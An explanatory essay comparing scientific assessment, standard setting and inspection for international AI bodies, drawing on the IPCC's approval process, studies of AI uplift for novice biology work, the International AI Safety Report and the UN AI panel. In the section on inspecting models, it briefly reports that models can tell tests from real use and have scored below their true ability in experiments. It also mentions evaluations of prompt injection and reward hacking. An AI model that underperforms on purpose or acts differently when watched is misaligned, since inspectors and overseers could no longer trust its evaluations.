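# Scientific assessment, standard setting and inspection as functions of international AI bodies

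## The three functions and why they are told apart

Governments have set up international bodies to deal with many cross-border hazards, including nuclear weapons, air accidents and climate change. They are now discussing what such a body should do about artificial intelligence (AI). Three functions keep coming up: scientific assessment, standard setting and inspection. They differ most plainly in what they produce.

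Scientific assessment produces a report, in which a body publishes its judgement of what existing evidence shows, how certain that evidence is and where experts disagree, without telling governments what to do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example. Standard setting produces a rule, meaning a written requirement or method that states or companies must follow, or at least come under pressure to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes such rules for air travel. Inspection produces a finding about whether a particular state or company keeps a rule, or tells the truth about what it does. Inspectors get access to sites, records or systems to check this, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. Inspection is one part of verification, the whole process of judging compliance, which also draws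 on the party's own declarations, remote monitoring and analysis.

Calls for a new AI body often ask for more than one of these functions. In September 2026, for instance, leaders of more than 20 countries asked UN members to consider an institution that would set standards and enable verification. Whether one organisation could do both well depends on what each function requires.

### Seven models of an AI institution

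The distinction between scientific assessment, standard setting and inspection comes from the literature on how to design international institutions. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them by function into seven models. Four of the models overlap with these three functions.

| Model | Purpose | Common examples | Matching function |
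|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | A shared factual basis for states' decisions | IPCC | Scientific assessment |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Agreement among states on how to respond, often through informal norms | G7, G20, OECD | Standard setting, in part |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Consistent policies and standards across countries | ICAO, International Maritime Organization | Standard setting |
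| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Preventing the spread or reckless use of a dangerous technology | IAEA | Inspection, among other tools |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Early warning and a coordinated reaction | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | A shared scientific or engineering project | CERN, International Space Station | None |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Bringing a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | None |

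The three functions match Maas and Villalobos's seven models only loosely in places. Standard setting falls under two models, because they separate the forums where states work out a political position from the bodies that turn it into detailed regulation. Their enforcement model is considerably broader than inspection, since it includes bans, licences and export-control lists, which a government or agency may use to act on a finding. The models describe jobs, so one organisation can fit several. The IAEA appears under three, as a regulator, as the leading example of enforcement and, through its nuclear fuel bank, as a distributor of benefits.

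Joint research, benefit sharing and emergency response are separate from scientific assessment, standard setting and inspection. Joint research produces knowledge or machines, benefit sharing provides goods, and an emergency body acts in a crisis. These activities can still affect the three functions. For example, a state may accept inspectors more readily if it gets a share of the technology in return, and some proposals in the review rely on such a bargain.

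Maas and Villalobos also sketch hybrids. One, the "integrated regulator", would combine coordinating rules with monitoring and verification, which is close to what the leaders asked for three years later. They leave open how well the parts of a hybrid would work together, and they find that most of the 49 proposals are vague about the attributes an institution would need.

### Frontier AI and who can examine it

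The proposals about the gravest risks mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about virology. A model that was at the frontier eighteen months ago may no longer be there.

Very few organisations can build leading AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that continues, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN expert body. The panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in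 the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) puts the European Union's share of global AI computing capacity at 5% and concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI on their own.

Most states that cannot build a frontier model cannot examine one either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Expertise alone would not be enough because, as Bengio and colleagues describe, developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up and how a model did in internal tests. Developers also have internal models more capable than the ones they sell.

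Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, with 501 billion parameters. Outsiders can query an open-weight model without asking permission, but the weights alone do not disclose its training data. Publishing weights also does not help outsiders examine the models that companies keep in-house.

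### One claim, three products

Take the claim that an AI model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers call this kind of help "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with, say, internet access alone.

An assessor who examines the claim finds conflicting evidence. Models do very well on written questions. One of the people behind a later laboratory trial writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Novices with a model's help also do well on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Experts' scores were available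 for four of the sets, and the assisted novices beat them on three.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit in completion, but other results hint at one. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from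 0.74 (a handicap) to 2.62.

Experts disagree about how to interpret this. A common reassurance is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and struggle to write down. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes this and warns that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Its evidence includes conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because a novice may not be able to carry out a correct instruction. But the trial is dated, since it tested models from mid-2025.

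The methods differ so much that counting studies on each side would mislead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the main studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. One laboratory study had 8 participants, and another exercise compared 15 teams planning an attack on paper. Bengio and colleagues point out that a realistic study of weapons assistance might breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. They also note that governments often classify the relevant data. A fair summary is that language models had greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based tasks by 2025, but the largest public trial found no significant gain in finishing laboratory work, and we can conclude little from either result about the models released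 since.

Somebody has to write a rule to turn this evidence into requirements for developers, and the rule has to settle questions that the evidence leaves open. One is who counts as a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Another is where to set the threshold. If a rule required extra safeguards whenever a trial showed a statistically significant rise in completed work, the mid-2025 models would not need them on the results of Hong and colleagues. If the developer instead had to show that its model does not double a novice's chances, the same models would need the safeguards, because the range runs up to 2.62. The same data lead to different requirements because the rules differ in how much risk they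 allow and who bears the burden of proof, and no trial can decide either for the rule-makers.

At present, developers mostly decide this themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a framework with their own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues describe such risk management as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law. Anthropic has put the burden of proof on ruling out the risk. It added stronger protections to its most advanced model as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons. That rule is defensible, but competitors are free not to adopt it.

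The remaining question is whether a particular developer's model passed. The laboratory trial could not have answered this, because its participants could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the safety classifiers, filters that catch dangerous requests, were off. To reach a finding about one company, an inspector needs to test that company's model with and without its filters, and needs some assurance that customers will get the same model. The inspector also has to consider whether the model behaves differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that in experiments some have scored below their true ability.

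Here again the companies largely examine themselves. Reflection AI's report on Beam has a separate section on biological weapons. Among the outside evaluations it names, those by the firm Gray Swan cover adversarial robustness, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score), and one by the firm Irregular covers cyber capabilities. Such outside testing is useful, but a developer that chooses who tests it and on what is in a very different position from a party under inspection.

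### What a body may see, who can influence it, how it decides and how long it takes

Four questions bring out what each function needs. They concern access, independence, the decision rule and speed.

Access means what non-public information a body may see, and by what right. An assessment can rely largely on published research, although this is harder for AI than for climate science. Maas and Villalobos cite a concern raised by Bak-Coleman and others that researchers studying digital technologies often face restrictions on data, while climate researchers have plenty. Standard setters need to know which tests are practicable, and developers can tell them without opening their files. Inspectors need a right to see the files, because a company that is free to refuse has the most reason to do so when it has something to hide.

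Independence means that the people who make a finding are free from influence by the governments, companies and funders it affects. A scientific report needs independence because readers will discount the text if they suspect that a ministry or a company shaped it. Standard setting involves some influence by the affected parties, because states seldom accept obligations they had no part in writing, and companies know things about their products that rule-makers need to learn. The danger is that these parties use their influence to weaken the rules. The same influence would disqualify an inspection, at least where the inspected party could choose the inspector or edit the result.

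The decision rule is how a body settles its text or finding, whether by consensus, by vote, or by the judgement of a chair or official. Consensus here means agreement without sustained formal objection, which need not be unanimity. In a scientific assessment, scientists who cannot agree on the size of an uplift effect can print both estimates and explain the gap. A standard cannot contain two thresholds, so somebody has to give way, and Maas and Villalobos note the concern that bodies with very broad membership may be slow to agree and then settle on the lowest common denominator. Consensus is harder still to reach on an adverse inspection finding, and there will be few such findings if each needs the consent of the party it names.

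Speed matters to all three functions in different ways. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out the same month but covered only evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include this trial, the largest public one on one of its central questions. Assessors can add missed evidence in the next edition or a short update. A rule has to last longer than any one model, which is a reason to base it on a level of capability and keep the list of tests easy to revise. Inspection has the strictest deadline, because a finding has to come before the model's release to prevent harm. This matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the weights after publication.

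## How the IPCC assesses evidence and how governments approve it

The IPCC reports to governments on the state of climate research and does no research of its own. Representatives of its 195 member states meet as "the Panel" to commission and accept reports. The Panel elects a Bureau of experts to lead the work. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how societies adapt, and ways to limit emissions (mitigation). Each group writes a long report in every assessment cycle, and a synthesis report then combines the three. A cycle takes about six years and involves thousands of volunteer scientists (Pearce and Mahony, 2023).

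Governments have had a large part in the IPCC from the start. In the 1980s, scientists meeting under the UN Environment Programme warned about climate change with little government involvement. *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation* (Hai, 2021) describes how powerful states, above all the United States, then pushed for the creation of the IPCC in 1988 because they wanted more control over what scientists could report and how far they could go in suggesting policy.

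### From outline to final draft

The IPCC (2013) sets out the steps for preparing a report in Appendix A to its governing principles. Work begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to go ahead with the report and, if so, agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Through the Panel, governments therefore help to choose the report's questions before its authors start reviewing the evidence.

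Next, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the bureau of each working group selects them and may add experts whom nobody nominated. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience, and a balance of men and women. Author teams should normally include at least two people from developing countries. Coordinating lead authors run each chapter, lead authors write its sections, and contributing authors supply text or data on particular points.

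The first draft goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. The authors revise it and send the second draft to both governments and experts for at least another eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments. Governments can ask for changes at this stage but, as Hai points out, have no formal power to force them. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it, to check that the authors have dealt properly with the substantive comments. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what governments asked for and how the authors responded.

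Appendix A requires authors to record scientifically valid positions that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. They also have to express uncertainty in calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary based on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement among researchers. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.

The sixth assessment cycle took about seven and a half years, from October 2015, when the Panel elected a new Bureau, to March 2023, when it released the synthesis report. The three working groups had nearly 800 authors. Their reports cited some 66,000 publications, counting each one once for every group that cited it, and received close to 200,000 review comments. According to The New Republic, Working Group III alone used 18,000 papers for a report of nearly 3,000 pages. Working Group I stopped accepting new papers at the end of January 2021, so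 the physical science in the synthesis report was more than two years old when the report came out.

### Evidence that anyone can check

IPCC authors can do this work without privileged access. Under Appendix A, they should give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they check the quality themselves. They may not use blogs, broadcasts or results that a scientist has passed on privately. Authors who want to cite a source that is not publicly available must send a copy to the working group's support staff. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps it after publication. Authors therefore have little use for confidential documents, which they could not show to reviewers.

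The IPCC can work under such a rule because the evidence on climate change is mostly public. Researchers in many countries independently measure temperatures, ice and greenhouse gases, so a government that withheld its own measurements would hide very little. An IPCC task force writes the methods states use to count their emissions, but the assessment authors do not audit any state's figures. Hai cites the political scientist Erik Voeten, who argues that bodies like the IPCC matter more because they give states a common reference point than because they supply expertise that states lack. Many of the IPCC's experts are state employees anyway. An AI body modelled on the IPCC could not count on evidence being this public.

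A publicly available source can still be unreliable. In its 2007 report, Working Group II said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article, and no sound study supported it. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The claim was in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages. It remained after two rounds of review, and governments had not gone over it line by line because it was not in the summary.

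The IPCC called its assessments an international gold standard but conceded that no such exercise could be entirely free of errors, according to a summary of its statement on procedures by the IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In March 2010 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had created to advise international bodies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council reported that August that the assessment process was successful overall, but that review editors should make fuller use of their authority.

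The Panel took almost two years to act on all the recommendations. In November 2011 it revised its rules on expert review and on the sessions that approve summaries (IPCC, 2011). It made the last decisions, on governance, conflicts of interest and communications, in June 2012 (IPCC, 2012). Under the conflict-of-interest policy, Bureau members, authors and review editors must disclose financial and professional interests that could impair their objectivity. A strong scientific opinion does not in itself count as a conflict.

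In May 2011, the Panel adopted a protocol for correcting errors. Anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat, which passes it to the current co-chairs of the working group concerned. If they or their bureau think it deserves action, they consult the authors who led the chapter. Those authors either draft a correction, with outside help if they need it, or explain in writing why they disagree that they made a mistake. A small review group then examines the passage, and if the dispute continues, the IPCC chair appoints a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. Several of these steps have a two-month limit. If people accept that there is an error but cannot agree how to correct it, the chair can sign a "Contested Erratum", which leaves the question to a later assessment.

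The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody can use it to add later findings or to replace the authors' judgement with their own. This limit is sensible for a body with nearly 200 member governments, some of which would otherwise have strong reason to keep filing corrections. It also means that a report that was accurate when published but has since become outdated stays unchanged until the next one.

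### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse the reports at the end of the process. The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, which differ in how closely governments go through the text.

| Endorsement | What governments do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree the text line by line | Summaries for policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the synthesis report |
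| Acceptance | Agree that the text as a whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through it line by line | Full working group reports |

Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is the short document that ministers, journalists and courts mostly quote. The authors remain responsible for the chapters of a full report, and its cover must state that it has been accepted by governments but "not approved in detail".

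The working group's co-chairs draft the summary. Experts and governments review it alongside the full report's second draft, and governments then send another round of written comments. *Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the approval sessions, reports that the final draft often reaches governments only a day, or even an hour, before the meeting opens. At the meeting, delegates go through the summary one sentence at a time. A country that dislikes a sentence proposes a change, others support or oppose it, and the coordinating lead authors look for wording that satisfies the delegates and still matches the report's chapters. Delegates work on harder passages in smaller contact groups. Once the working group has approved the summary, the full Panel can note disagreements but cannot change the text.

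Under IPCC principles, governments are to make every effort to reach consensus. If they cannot agree on a report, it can explain and record their differing views. If they cannot agree on a procedural question, they can vote under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. In practice, delegates keep negotiating until nobody objects. Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist and an author of the 2014 mitigation report, told Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, that "any diplomat can veto any sentence."

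The authors' one strong defence is that the summary must be consistent with the full report. Governments certify this consistency when they approve the summary, and the IPCC expects the coordinating lead authors to help ensure it. An author can therefore resist a sentence that contradicts the chapters, but resisting a deletion is much harder because a summary that omits a finding is still consistent with the report. As a result, line-by-line approval keeps out false statements fairly well but does little to stop governments from removing inconvenient findings. If delegates agree on new wording in the summary, the authors may also adjust the chapters to match, but only as far as consistency requires, and they have to list the changes.

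Governments tend to ask for wording that suits their interests. Hai placed states and disputed statements on a single scale, based on which states supported which statements. Large polluters favoured sentences that stressed the cost of cutting emissions, while the countries most vulnerable to climate change favoured sentences about the cost of unchecked warming. Governments were more likely to get a compromise where the IPCC had signalled greater uncertainty. When two states started on opposite sides of a wording dispute and then compromised, they agreed more often in later UN climate negotiations, though the effect faded. This gives some support to the idea that negotiating over a summary has diplomatic value, but Hai's study is a preliminary draft, and states that were already moving closer together might have compromised in both places anyway.

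Delegates also have more influence than their changes in the session show. *Governmental Approval*, another book chapter on the process, argues that IPCC authors have to consider governments' conflicting interests while drafting. Authors may therefore leave out sentences they expect delegates to reject.

This makes it hard to tell from a finished summary what governments changed. The New Republic observed that readers of Working Group III's 63-page summary in the sixth cycle would struggle to find direct language about phasing out coal, oil and gas, although the full report was stark about the consequences of continued fossil fuel use. Delegates had edited that summary in the longest approval session the IPCC had held up to then. Governments may have removed such language, but we would need to see the draft to show that they did, because a summary about one-fiftieth the length of the report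 has to leave out most of it.

### The 2014 summary on mitigation

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's summary for the IPCC's fifth assessment. The draft grouped countries by income and compared the groups' emissions in both text and figures.

*IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock 2014) explains why almost everyone disliked something in the material. Industrialised countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution, which implied that they should do more. But over the latest decade their emissions had begun to level off while those of upper-middle-income countries rose rapidly, and emerging economies did not want that on the record before the talks on a new climate treaty in Paris the next year. Some delegates also had a reasonable technical objection, that countries with similar incomes can have very different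 emissions. David Victor, a political scientist who helped write the report, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. The delegates could not agree and time was short, so they removed the material entirely.

The same summary's section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, was responsible for the section and spent two hours in a contact group on it. He published his letter of protest to the working group's co-chairs in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins 2014). By his account, governments would approve the section only without text that made any of them uncomfortable, which meant deleting almost 75% of it. In a follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments objected to the text because it conflicted with their negotiating positions, and that they had not questioned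 its scientific validity.

The country groupings remained unchanged in the full report and in the technical summary, a longer digest that governments do not approve line by line. Victor and colleagues adapted a chart from the technical summary for an article in *Science* that July. The data were still available, but they were missing from the document that most people read.

*Science* published three articles on the affair, all by people who had worked on the report. Victor and his co-authors complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust after years of work and extensive review. They also argued that the cuts had removed useful information, such as how trade affects emissions. Victor told Howard that he would ideally like a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats, but could not imagine governments agreeing to one. Kolstad, who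 did not contribute to the articles, said there was a perception that the summary was a censored version of what the authors had written, but he also thought it would be a mistake to move policymakers away from the process.

Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors defended the process in *Political implications of data presentation*. They argued that governments have some ownership of the summary because they approve it rather than merely accept it, and that this sets the IPCC's work apart from many technical reports. Shutting governments out would probably make the summary less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier, so that fewer disputes would come as a surprise in the last week.

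Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, wrote the third article with Jan Minx, who headed its support staff. Edenhofer argued that the summary remained scientifically credible because the authors had kept it consistent with the full report. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* describes the division of labour he and Minx proposed. Scientists would be mapmakers who lay out the routes to different climate goals, and policymakers would be navigators who choose among them.

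The disagreement is about how much omission from the summary is acceptable in return for governments' endorsement. Nobody in this exchange accused governments of putting a falsehood into it. On the remedy that Dubash and colleagues proposed, Victor's argument seems stronger. The report had drawn 38,000 review comments, and he said almost none of them hinted at the dispute over country data in Berlin. A government that can veto a sentence in the final week has little reason to reveal its objections earlier, however many meetings the authors arrange.

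The case for government ownership has merit, but it is harder to test because the IPCC has never published a summary without government approval for comparison. When the IPCC states flatly that humans are responsible for most of the observed climate change, oil exporters have agreed to that sentence too, and they cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. Victor himself said that such declarative statements reflect a tremendous consensus. This endorsement is very valuable on the causes of warming, but governments were not willing to endorse findings on which countries' emissions are growing, so the summary left them out.

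### The timetable of the seventh cycle

Governments can also delay an assessment long before there is a summary to approve, because the Panel has to agree on the schedule. For the seventh cycle, it has failed to agree on one at six meetings in a row over nearly three years.

The dispute is about whether to finish all three working group reports in time to inform the second global stocktake, which ends in late 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate summit. Countries carry out a stocktake every five years under the Paris Agreement to review their collective progress. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries among those that want the reports finished by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that resist the faster schedule.

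*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained after the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

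The schedule options hardly differ for Working Group I, but their dates for Working Group III span ten months. Governments have argued about the schedule for roughly 30 months.

Among the countries that want more time, India says that a compressed schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part, and that the IPCC's job is wider than serving one review. Saudi Arabia points to overlapping review periods and the limited capacity of smaller governments. These concerns carry less weight because the least developed countries, as a group, want the faster schedule. The IPCC and stocktake calendars were already mismatched in 2017, when the Panel considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with updates halfway, or a seven-year cycle with special reports for each stocktake. Its task group ended in deadlock then too.

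In Addis Ababa, some countries objected to budget proposals because they seemed to favour one of the disputed timetables, and the meeting ended without a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that the IPCC chair, Jim Skea, called this a "profound disappointment". The IPCC had funds, but Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat could not spend them on its daily work or on meetings of authors and governments.

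Governments met again online in early December and agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea described as a "severe compromise". They put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all the planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

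The IPCC has not lost three years of scientific work, because authors have kept drafting throughout. But Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later publication have probably got much of what they wanted without winning a vote or persuading other governments. Consensus protects a minority from decisions it cannot accept, but on questions of timing it also lets a minority get its way by withholding agreement.

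Long negotiations also leave some countries absent from the final decisions, and because only objections count, absent countries are treated as agreeing. An earlier round of the timetable talks, in China, overran by more than 30 hours. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that many delegations from small island states and the least developed countries had to leave before the final decisions. Quartz reports that no delegates from Africa or South America remained at the end of one approval session that overran. Meeting online did not solve the problem. Before the December session, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief, for its *Q&A* (2026) on the budget deal, that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take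 part.

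## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Two groups of experts write international assessments of AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, a series begun in 2024 on the risks of general-purpose AI. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, first met in March 2026 and covers AI's benefits and social effects as well as its risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

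Governments do not approve either group's text line by line, as they do with IPCC summaries. Both groups can therefore publish much faster than the IPCC, and no delegate can remove an inconvenient finding. But governments have not agreed to what the experts write, so the reports' authority depends on how the experts choose evidence, settle disagreements and handle conflicts of interest.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

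The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a report on the state of the science of advanced AI. Britain asked Bengio to lead it. Britain's AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has provided the secretariat. No treaty or charter establishes the report.

A team of researchers drafts the chapters under Bengio's direction, and reviewers from universities, companies and civil society comment on them. Governments take part through an expert advisory panel. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated the panel's members. In all, 96 experts contributed to that edition. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to do with the comments. Both full editions state that the independent experts had "full discretion" over the content.

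In practice, a government whose adviser objects to a sentence in the report can argue against it but cannot remove it. The drawback is that the government can later ignore the sentence, because it never agreed to it.

| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | AI summit in Paris |
| First key update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
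| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | AI summit in New Delhi |

The first full report was out of date on an important point before it appeared. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. It was too late to rewrite the chapters, so Bengio added a note at the front. He described the results, said they were evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate, and warned that the report's assessment of risks did not take them into account.

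Bengio could publish the note within weeks because no government had to agree to it. It was still a stopgap, because a reader who turned straight to a chapter would find a judgement that the report's own chair considered incomplete. The key updates were a better solution because they let the writers revise one subject at a time. The first came out less than nine months after the full report. Some evidence will always just miss the cutoff, as the laboratory trial of biology novices did in 2026.

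More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, including China, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one. Its refusal did not stop publication, as it might have under a consensus rule, but it weakens the report's standing in the country where most frontier developers are based.

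The series has a weaker legal footing than the UN panel. It has no charter, so each new edition depends on some governments choosing to sponsor it, which makes its future less secure than its record suggests. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Bengio, the chair, pledged continued support for such reporting at a session on the report on 20 February 2026, but his pledge does not commit governments.

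### How the UN chose its 40 experts

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The resolution created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where states discuss policy. The panel presents its annual report there, so the UN has separated the people who assess the evidence from the governments that decide how to respond.

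The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count* lists the other main conditions, which include gender and geographic balance and a duty to disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect the co-chairs. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. The panel has interpreted this as excluding the misuse of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain, so its work does not cover part of one of the most serious risks.

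Governments disagreed in the negotiations about how much contact they should have with the experts. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a greater say in nominations and a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

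The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate design. Working groups would publish reports twice a year, with extra ones on timely topics, and an advisory council could review the annual report. The paper presented this review as a way to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel that governments created has no such council.

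More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places on the panel. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nominated the 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

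Guterres said the panel would let every member state engage "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity, as Euronews (2026) reported. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

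Her point about authority is hard to reconcile with a body that can only publish reports. Her point about selection is stronger, because three UN bodies had a great deal of discretion in cutting 2,600 names to 40. The membership at least looks broad, with 37 countries represented and only China, Germany and the United States having two members each. The American government voted against the panel, though two American professors now sit on it.

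### The rules that the resolution left open

The IPCC's member governments set its rules of procedure in a plenary. The UN panel has no plenary of states, and the resolution did not specify how the panel should write its rules. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of political expediency. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the procedures and then administer them.

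This left basic questions open when the panel first met, such as how it would prepare and approve reports, how it would decide when members disagreed, and who would handle conflicts of interest. The panel can change its methods without negotiating for three years with nearly 200 governments, but its leaders also write the rules that constrain them. Because no government oversees these experts, they have more reason to publish the rules early.

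The panel's members first met in March and had to deliver a report for the first Global Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. They held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch on 1 July that they had written the report in about a month and a half, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The panel described the report as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas the IPCC holds two rounds of outside review before publication.

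The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, and according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, it will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May. Unless the panel starts its review early, the full report could be short of time, as the preliminary one was.

### "Broad consensus"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" among its members and says no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa instead called the content "the minimum we all agree on" and said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation.

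These two rules differ, but both hide disagreement, which the panel's mandate is to document along with consensus. If every member agreed to everything, the findings that some of them disputed must have been softened or left out. If members could hold reservations, some sentences have dissenters whom readers cannot identify. Governments would have learned more from a note that several members rejected a finding, with their reasons.

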